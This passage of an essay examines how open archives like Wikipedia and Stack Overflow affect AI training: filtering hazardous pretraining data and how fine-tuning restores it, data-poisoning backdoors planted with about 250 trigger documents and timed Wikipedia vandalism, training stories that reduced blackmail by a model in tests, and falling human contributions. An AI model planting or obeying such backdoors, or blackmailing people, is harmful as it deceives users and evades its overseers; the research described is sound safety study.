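The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the hazardous questions. When they had to answer without seeing the options, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred.

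That resistance has limits. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could keep going. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting good documents to be harder, and it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Filtering also did not help when the prompt already included a passage containing the answer. A filtered model that can search an open archive may therefore still give the answer, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could often find it without the model. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material, helped with such prompts, but no defence held up against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

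Filtering training data seems to work for limiting what a model knows but not for improving how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a filter can remove, while a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it. This fits the results on AI writing, where good examples helped more than filtering did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. It lists the drawbacks of filtering too, including filtering errors and damage to dataset quality.

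Later work has tried to make the method more precise and more durable:

- **Smaller cuts.** *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) starts from the problem that unwanted passages often sit inside harmless documents, so deleting whole documents loses good text. It filters individual tokens instead.
- **Active suppression.** Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, mixed ordinary pretraining with steps that push the model away from predicting unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.
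- **Separate modules.** In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a way to confine hazardous knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off.
- **Biological models.** Some developers leave viral data out of models that predict protein or DNA sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well this resists fine-tuning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that testers could often get one such model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins despite the exclusions.

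An archive has good reasons to label hazardous items rather than leave all this to developers. Its staff and depositors know the material, so they can identify hazards more accurately than a keyword list would. Greater accuracy spares harmless documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' second check showed. Labels would also help small developers who can't afford their own filters. Developers could use the labels to confine hazardous papers to a separate module of the model.

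But a public label also helps attackers find hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out as a precaution. If collecting good documents is the main obstacle to restoring a model's dangerous knowledge, an archive that labeled its most hazardous papers would remove much of that obstacle. Few librarians could judge how hazardous a virology paper is anyway.

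Grading is more practical where specialists already handle the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five levels for pathogen data, based on how much each type would help an AI model gain dangerous abilities, and rules for governing newly created data. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of questions for testing whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends that developers remove one category of content from pretraining data and that verified scientists keep access to another.

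A general archive such as arXiv should keep its subject categories accurate and let AI developers decide which papers are hazardous. Pathogen databases should grade new material by hazard when scientists deposit it, and restrict access to the most hazardous data instead of putting a warning on a file that anyone can download. Restricting papers that have been public for years would achieve little, because copies already exist elsewhere.

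### Planted text

People can also change a model's behaviour by planting text where developers will collect it. Researchers call this data poisoning. A common form creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of documents to poison a large model as a small one, rather than a fixed percentage of the corpus. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, half of them on an amount of text proportional to their size and the others on half or twice that amount. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents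 but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the attack taught a model to switch from English to German, and when it taught a fine-tuned model to obey harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Their results suggest that an attacker may need very little text, but they did not demonstrate the attack on a finished product.

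Wikipedia is an obvious target for data poisoning because anyone can edit it and nearly every AI developer trains on it. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of the Dolma corpus. Editors remove most vandalism, but a snapshot taken before they notice it will still contain it.

Review and delay should reduce this risk, though nobody appears to have measured by how much. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 articles and editors undo 90% of the changes within a week. A snapshot taken immediately contains 1,000 planted passages. A snapshot limited to versions that have stood for a week contains 100, the number at which Souly and colleagues' attack failed. The delay has to come before Wikimedia chooses which version to include. Using an old dump doesn't help, because a 2023 dump still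 contains any vandalism that was there when it was made.

Review protects journals and libraries in a similar way. An attacker would have to get hundreds of papers past referees, or hundreds of fake books onto a library's shelves. Referees do not look for hidden triggers, but they would probably notice pages of gibberish. They would be less likely to catch a falsehood that looks like ordinary scholarship. A journal that prints anything for a fee offers no protection.

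This conflicts with Wikimedia's paid service, whose selling point is speed. A chatbot that answers from the latest version of an article unavoidably runs some risk of repeating vandalism, but for pretraining Wikimedia could offer a delayed file of only the versions that editors have left in place.

### How the four responses affect each kind of text

The table's first row gives effects that researchers have measured by changing the training text. The rows below it are inferences about what an institution's response would do.

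| | Writing about AI | Argument and correction | Hazardous knowledge | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | Good examples cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and removing AI writing cut them to 31% | Examples with reasons worked better than bare examples | Filtering withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | 250 documents planted a backdoor at every size tested |
| **Inferred: opt-outs** | Sober accounts leave the corpora of developers who comply, and fiction stays | Talk pages disappear more completely than articles, which have many mirrors | Dangerous and harmless papers leave together | Developers may turn to copies that nobody reviews |
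| **Inferred: blocking** | New research on AI takes longer to reach open corpora | The articles survive in dumps, but many discussions do not | Chatbots can't fetch the blocked pages either | Fresh vandalism is harder to collect, but so are later repairs |
| **Inferred: contracts** | A customer can ask for a chosen collection | A feed can include discussions and the edits that followed | The institution can check who receives sensitive files, where licences allow | A feed can supply versions that editors have checked |
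| **Inferred: published corpora** | Curators can gather real accounts of good and bad conduct | Curators can keep each argument together with its outcome | Curators can leave out dangerous files | Anyone can inspect the files, but one bad file reaches every user |

Opt-outs are a poor tool for all of these purposes because they usually apply to a whole site. A medical archive that opts out of training removes its few dangerous papers from compliant corpora, but also the pages that improved models' medical knowledge in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Someone who wants the dangerous papers can still download them. Contracts and published corpora let an institution treat different material differently, but sorting the material costs money.

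Planted text is the one case where the amount of clean text seems to matter little. If a fixed number of planted documents is enough for an attack to work, an institution has little effect on the attack whether it withdraws good pages or supplies more. It can, however, offer text that someone has checked.

### Supplying text on purpose

If training text shapes how models behave, a commons institution could go beyond avoiding harm and deliberately publish material that teaches models to behave well, such as histories of people who admitted mistakes or discussions in which both sides gave reasons.

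Developers already generate training text to shape how their models behave. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 14 million tokens of AI-written stories in which an AI follows its developer's principles, and this significantly reduced the model's misbehaviour. A larger set of such documents cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. Outsiders have little say in what goes into those stories. A public collection would at least let anyone read the material and object to it.

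Real documents may also be safer than invented ones. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a capable model might recognise fabricated documents and come to distrust the people who made them. Commenters replied that there is no evidence for this and that developers could tell the model which texts are fiction. One was more interested in giving extra weight to real documents, but doubted that enough exist. There may be enough at Anthropic's scale of 14 million tokens, which is about 140 books of 100,000 tokens each. Libraries hold far more than that on ethics, law and public inquiries. It is unknown whether books written for human readers would have the same effect as stories written for training.

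An institution that tries to improve models' values has to choose those values, and people may disagree with its choice. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applied the same general method to compassion for animals, using about 5 million tokens of documents. Many people share that value, but a livestock farmer and an animal rights campaigner would disagree about how far a model should take it. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that any technique for shaping a model's values could serve people with bad ones.

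Wikipedia has the most to lose. Readers trust it partly because its editors are supposed to describe disputes without taking sides. If editors believed that an article's main audience was a model, campaigners would have a new reason to rewrite it, and volunteers would spend more time resisting them. Adding examples of admirable AI to influence models would also make Wikipedia a worse encyclopedia.

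The objection is much weaker when the institution only packages what people wrote for other reasons. Wikimedia could publish talk pages in a clean format, linked to the edits that followed, without asking any editor to write differently. A code archive could do the same with reviews. Choosing what to include still involves judgement, since a collection limited to polite arguments would give a false picture of how people disagree. The institution could reduce this problem by releasing every discussion with its outcome marked and letting developers choose.

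A university or charity with an openly stated purpose is better placed than a commons institution to commission new text meant to influence models. It could release the text as a separate corpus, with its aims, authors and funders listed on the first page. Developers who don't share those aims could then leave it out without also having to exclude an encyclopedia. The evidence doesn't yet justify a large investment, because OpenAI found no consistent benefit in realistic tasks. A developer and an institution could start more cheaply by training two small models, one with talk pages and one without, and comparing how they respond when a user shows them that they are wrong.

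## Whether people keep adding to the commons

AI developers already hold most of the text that commons institutions have published, and no licence, opt-out or block can take it back. They do not yet hold what people will write in future. Stack Overflow has a very large archive but now receives few new questions. The site's chief executive said in 2024 that it had more than 59 million questions and answers, in OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*. In July 2026 users asked 1,442 questions, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, a rate of about 17,000 a year.

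A company that trained on the 2024 copy still has all of it, but the copy contains nothing about software released since then, and repeating it in training doesn't help. People still have programming questions, but many now ask a chatbot. The exchange stays with the company that runs the chatbot, so other developers and readers can't use it.

### From a chatbot's answer to a missing edit

When someone asks a chatbot why leaves are green instead of opening Wikipedia's photosynthesis article, Wikipedia loses a visit, a tiny chance that the reader corrects a mistake, and a larger chance that they respond to a donation banner. If this happens often enough, too few newcomers replace the editors who leave, articles go out of date, and later models train on those outdated articles. Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, adds in *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) that editors keep going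 partly because they can see that people read their work.

According to the Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27, roughly 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month, 273,000 edit it, and 7.7 million donated in a recent year. For every million readers, there are about 182 editors and 5,100 donors. If 8% of readers left and the numbers of editors and donors fell in proportion, Wikipedia would lose about 22,000 editors and 616,000 donors.

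Editing will probably fall less than readership, because the first readers to leave are those who want a single fact, and few of them would ever have edited. The fall may also take years to appear, since most of the work comes from people who joined long ago.

### Wikipedia's readers

In October 2025 the Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. The decline appeared once it applied a new method of identifying bots, adopted after the suspicious surge of visits that spring, as MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* explains. The figure therefore depends on how well it can recognise disguised bots. The Foundation blames the decline on chatbots and search engines that answer questions directly, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.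 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, called the fall "meaningful" but "not a disaster" in June 2026, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*.

Henner doubts that AI is the main cause, though he thinks it has sped up the decline. He counts 194 billion page views across Wikimedia's sites in 2016 and 177 billion in 2025, a fall of 9% while the number of internet users grew by 83%. He thinks younger people prefer short fragments to articles. His page-view figures are weaker evidence than he suggests, because if the 8% fall held for the whole of 2025, views in 2024 were about 192 billion, and nearly all of the nine-year decline came in the last year. New registrations are better evidence of an older problem, since they fell by 36% over the same period, from 317,000 a month to 202,000.

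*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Google began showing them to all American users in May 2024 but had not made them standard in Germany or France by the end of the study period in December 2024. The paper compares visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to their German versions, and does the same for a similar set of articles that exist in French.

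| Average monthly visits from search, per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English articles with a German version | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German versions | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English articles with a French version | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French versions | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits and the German versions kept 89.2%. The ratio is 0.945, so the English articles lost about 5.5% relative to the German versions. Relative to the French versions, they lost 4.8%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the effect of AI Overviews look nearly three times as large, because visits fell in every language, perhaps partly for seasonal reasons.

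The loss is about 100 million visits a month. Americans account for only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic, so if they caused the whole decline, they made roughly 14% fewer visits from search. That is an upper estimate, since Google extended the summaries to other countries during those months. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes using search referrals as a measure. Still, the comparison between versions of the same article is much better evidence that AI is keeping readers away than the 8% figure is.

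### Wikipedia's editors

The evidence on editing is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, write an encyclopedia article for each of 2,206 popular and fairly new Wikipedia titles. They treated the Wikipedia articles most similar to the model's versions as easy to replace. In the year after ChatGPT's launch, views of these articles fell relative to views of the articles that the model imitated badly. Edits also fell relative to that group, by about seven a month for articles up to six months old, but that difference could be due to chance.

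Edits to the articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate well hardly changed. The gap between the two groups opened because the articles it imitated badly gained edits. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so many of those articles may have covered recent events, which attract editors anyway.

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors in most of the language editions it examined. Three of the five editions with a significant change were in languages where ChatGPT was not available.

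*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 25 years of English Wikipedia. Monthly article edits have fallen by 55% and the number of people making them by 69%, in a decline that began around 2007. The most active 1% of editors now do a larger share of the work. After ChatGPT's launch, edits to policy pages and to their discussions fell by 22% and 25% relative to article edits, but the trends showed almost no lasting change. Because the study uses article editing as its baseline, it can't show whether ChatGPT reduced article editing itself.

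Editors were leaving Wikipedia long before chatbots, and nobody has yet shown that chatbots made them leave faster. The earlier decline also matters for training data, because the number of people joining policy discussions each month has fallen by 78% and Wikipedia now produces much less of the reasoned debate that might help models learn to argue well.

### Stack Overflow and other question sites

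Monthly questions on Stack Overflow peaked at 207,000 in March 2014. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* and Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* both stress that the decline began years before generative AI. But it later sped up. Users were still asking roughly 100,000 questions a month when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the site had been losing about 8% a year since the peak. At that rate, it would have had more than 70,000 questions in July 2026, about 50 times the actual number.

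*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reviews earlier studies of the first months after ChatGPT's release. One estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months, with the largest drops in the most widely used programming languages. Another found that newer users accounted for most of the decline. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports a further 78% drop in the year to December 2025 and attributes it to coding assistants that work inside programmers' own tools.

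Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, give a reason to distrust some of the early estimates of ChatGPT's effect. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities, over the same six calendar months before and after the launch. Posts to the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. When they repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found apparent effects as large as the published ones. Communities that answer idle questions, for example, lost 18% of their posts after the launch, but had already been shrinking at about that rate.

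This casts doubt on the 25% figure, which came from comparing Stack Overflow with other websites. It can't explain a fall from roughly 100,000 questions to 1,442. Reddit may have held up because people go there partly for company, and because a good answer about a lease or a rash depends on details that a stranger can ask about.

A smaller site shows how AI and older trends can overlap. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of the Stack Exchange site for programmers who use the Ethereum blockchain. Questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to nearly 13. Chatbots may have caused the drop in questions, but they didn't cause the loss of the most highly rated users, who had already left. Those users' share of accepted answers fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

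The questions people still ask on Stack Overflow are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 Python questions from the site. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions declined mainly in popular topics, where models had the most training data.

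Even when the share of advanced questions rises from 15% to 53.8%, their number falls if the total drops by more than 72%. Stack Overflow lost 78% of its questions in 2025 alone, so unless Python held up much better than the rest of the site, people are posting fewer hard questions too. This matters for future corpora because models most lack hard questions on rare topics.

### Whether training itself puts people off

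People might also stop sharing because they object to AI companies using their work. In the protest over Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI, a user called Ben replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message because the site doesn't let users delete popular posts. Moderators restored the text within an hour and suspended him for a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*. Despite the headline, nobody seems to have counted the protesters, and they probably explain little of a decline that was already under way.

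A protester quoted in Ars Technica's *Stack Overflow users sabotage their posts after OpenAI deal* (2024) complained that Stack Overflow could change its policies "without prior consultation of your stakeholders". The objection is to who decides as well as to AI. The posts were already under an open licence, and developers had been training AI models on them for years without comparable protests.

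The best evidence I know of comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free use. In 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 of them for AI research. The economist Christian Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with other Unsplash photographers. Those whose pictures were included left at a higher rate and uploaded new work much more slowly, and successful professionals reacted most strongly. The result may not carry over to Wikipedia, whose editors sell nothing and expect others to reuse their articles, but it could apply to illustrators, or to programmers who use public code to win clients.

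No large survey appears to have asked Wikipedia editors or open-source programmers whether AI training makes them share less. Licence changes are a little easier to observe. Some scholarly publishers have moved from CC BY to CC BY-NC-ND, but the publisher often made that decision, and it doesn't show that researchers are writing less.

### Text that AI writes for the commons

Some new contributions come from AI. Creston Brooks and colleagues estimated in 2024 that more than 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles were AI-generated. They had set their detectors to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, so the excess over that baseline was closer to 4%. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, reports that the AI-generated share of new articles is still growing.

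Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* examined new articles by people in the organisation's training programmes, which teach students and academics to edit. Of the articles that a detector flagged as AI-generated, more than two-thirds cited real sources that did not contain the information in the article, and only a few cited invented sources. A reader or a developer's quality filter could detect the more common fault only by checking the cited source.

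Communities have responded with different rules:

- **Stack Overflow** banned AI-generated answers within days of ChatGPT's release.
- **English Wikipedia** made it easier to delete unreviewed AI-written pages in 2025, and in March 2026 its editors decided to block text from language models altogether.
- **Gentoo and NetBSD**, two operating system projects, restricted AI-generated code in 2024. QEMU, which makes software for simulating computers, followed in 2025 because contributors could not be sure they had the right to license such code.
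- **Fedora**, a version of Linux, allows AI help as long as a person takes responsibility for the result and discloses significant use.

Bans on AI-written contributions are hard to enforce. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracked words typical of ChatGPT in answers across the network. Part of the rise in these words came from people who had posted regularly both before and after ChatGPT's release, though some may have picked up the words without using it to write their answers. Disclosure rules also depend on honesty, but they produce labels that developers can use, while people who break a ban have good reason to hide it.

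These rules also affect new contributors. Experienced editors can use AI drafts safely because they know what Wikipedia requires of a source. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* cites research in which newcomers had to judge whether a draft met those requirements before they had learned how. A ban prevents this, but it may also turn away people who would have learned.

Training on AI-written text can damage later models, an effect called model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, had it write the training text for the next version, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, a passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one article in 10,000 uses a certain dialect word. If a model learns this rate perfectly and writes 10,000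 articles, there is about a 37% chance, (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, that none of them contains the word, in which case a model trained only on those articles can't learn it.

In practice, developers keep the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse when each round added AI-written text to the earlier data instead of replacing that data. Developers deliberately include much of the AI-written text in modern corpora. The narrower danger from the commons is that a model's mistake enters Wikipedia, looks like a checked fact, and reaches later models from a source that developers trust and repeat. Small language editions are most exposed because they have few editors to catch the mistake and little older text to outweigh it.

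### What Wikimedia plans

The Foundation treats the loss of readers as permanent. In its draft plan, it estimates that nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google, and describes that traffic as in "structural decline". It wants to find readers elsewhere, including through its mobile app, and to build personal dashboards that help readers become editors. Claessens (2026) reports in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that the Foundation presented its strategy for keeping Wikipedia visible behind chatbots in July 2026 at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference.

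On the conference's AI panel, *State of Wikimedia & AI 2026* (2026), Wales expected that someone who used to open three or four articles a month might soon open none, while their AI agent opened fifty. Wikimedia would then pay for the traffic but have nobody to ask for a donation. Another panelist, Netha Hussain, a doctor who edits medical articles, said AI had freed her from tedious formatting but left her with fewer people to discuss a citation with.

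Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed that AI agents should give something back, for instance by reporting on a talk page when two sources disagree. Chris Albon, who runs machine learning at the Wikimedia Foundation, thought Wikimedia could enforce such a rule but should not, because volunteers offer their work as a gift. Tang agreed that contributing should be voluntary. Reports would be a safer start than edits, but editors would still need time to read them.

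### Credit, money, blocking and a say in the terms

Of the possible responses, credit with a link acts most directly on the loop, because it can bring a reader back to the page. The Signpost reports that the Foundation will develop its framework for crediting Wikimedia content, count how many readers arrive from sites that use it, and look for at least four companies to feature its content with proper credit.

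Links in AI answers may bring few readers. Henner cites research that found people click through from 0.33% of chatbot answers, compared with 8.6% of Google searches. A million searches would then produce 86,000 visits, and a million chatbot answers 3,300. At Wikipedia's usual rate of 182 editors per million readers, the searches would bring about 16 editors and the chatbot answers fewer than one. AI Overviews already link to their sources, and Wikipedia is among those they cite most, but its search traffic still fell. By contrast, Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which AI Overviews raised the number of comments in Reddit communities by 12%, perhaps because a discussion gives people a reason to join in. A link that invited readers to check a disputed claim might work better for Wikipedia than a bare source name. Creative Commons' SourceConnection and the credit condition in Wikipedia's licence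 would do more for contributors if developers designed links that invited readers to take part.

Fees help the institution more than they help it recruit contributors. Wikimedia Enterprise supplied 4% of the Foundation's revenue in the year to June 2025, so an 8% fall in donations would cost the Foundation nearly twice what Enterprise earned. Donations had not yet suffered, since total revenue that year was a record. Fees can pay for better editing tools, but they can't replace contributors who notice mistakes. They can also put contributors off if the host appears to be selling their work without asking, as Stack Overflow did.

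Blocking crawlers keeps the site fast for editors, which matters most at small institutions whose sites keep crashing. But it does little to bring readers back, because a model can answer from copies it already holds. Blocking retrieval could drive away more readers, since the chatbot would give an older answer with no link. Strict limits also slow the tools volunteers use for their own work.

Giving contributors a say takes little effort, though the evidence for doing so comes mostly from disputes in which they were not consulted. In June 2023, many of Stack Exchange's volunteer moderators stopped work after the company told them to leave most suspected AI answers in place. They returned in August after the company negotiated new rules with them. English Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, wrote their own AI restrictions after long and sometimes heated debate. An institution planning a paid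 feed or a training corpus could publish the draft terms, let contributors object, and explain what it changed. Fewer and fewer editors take part in Wikipedia's policy discussions, so the Wikimedia Foundation would also need to consult editors on the pages where they already work.
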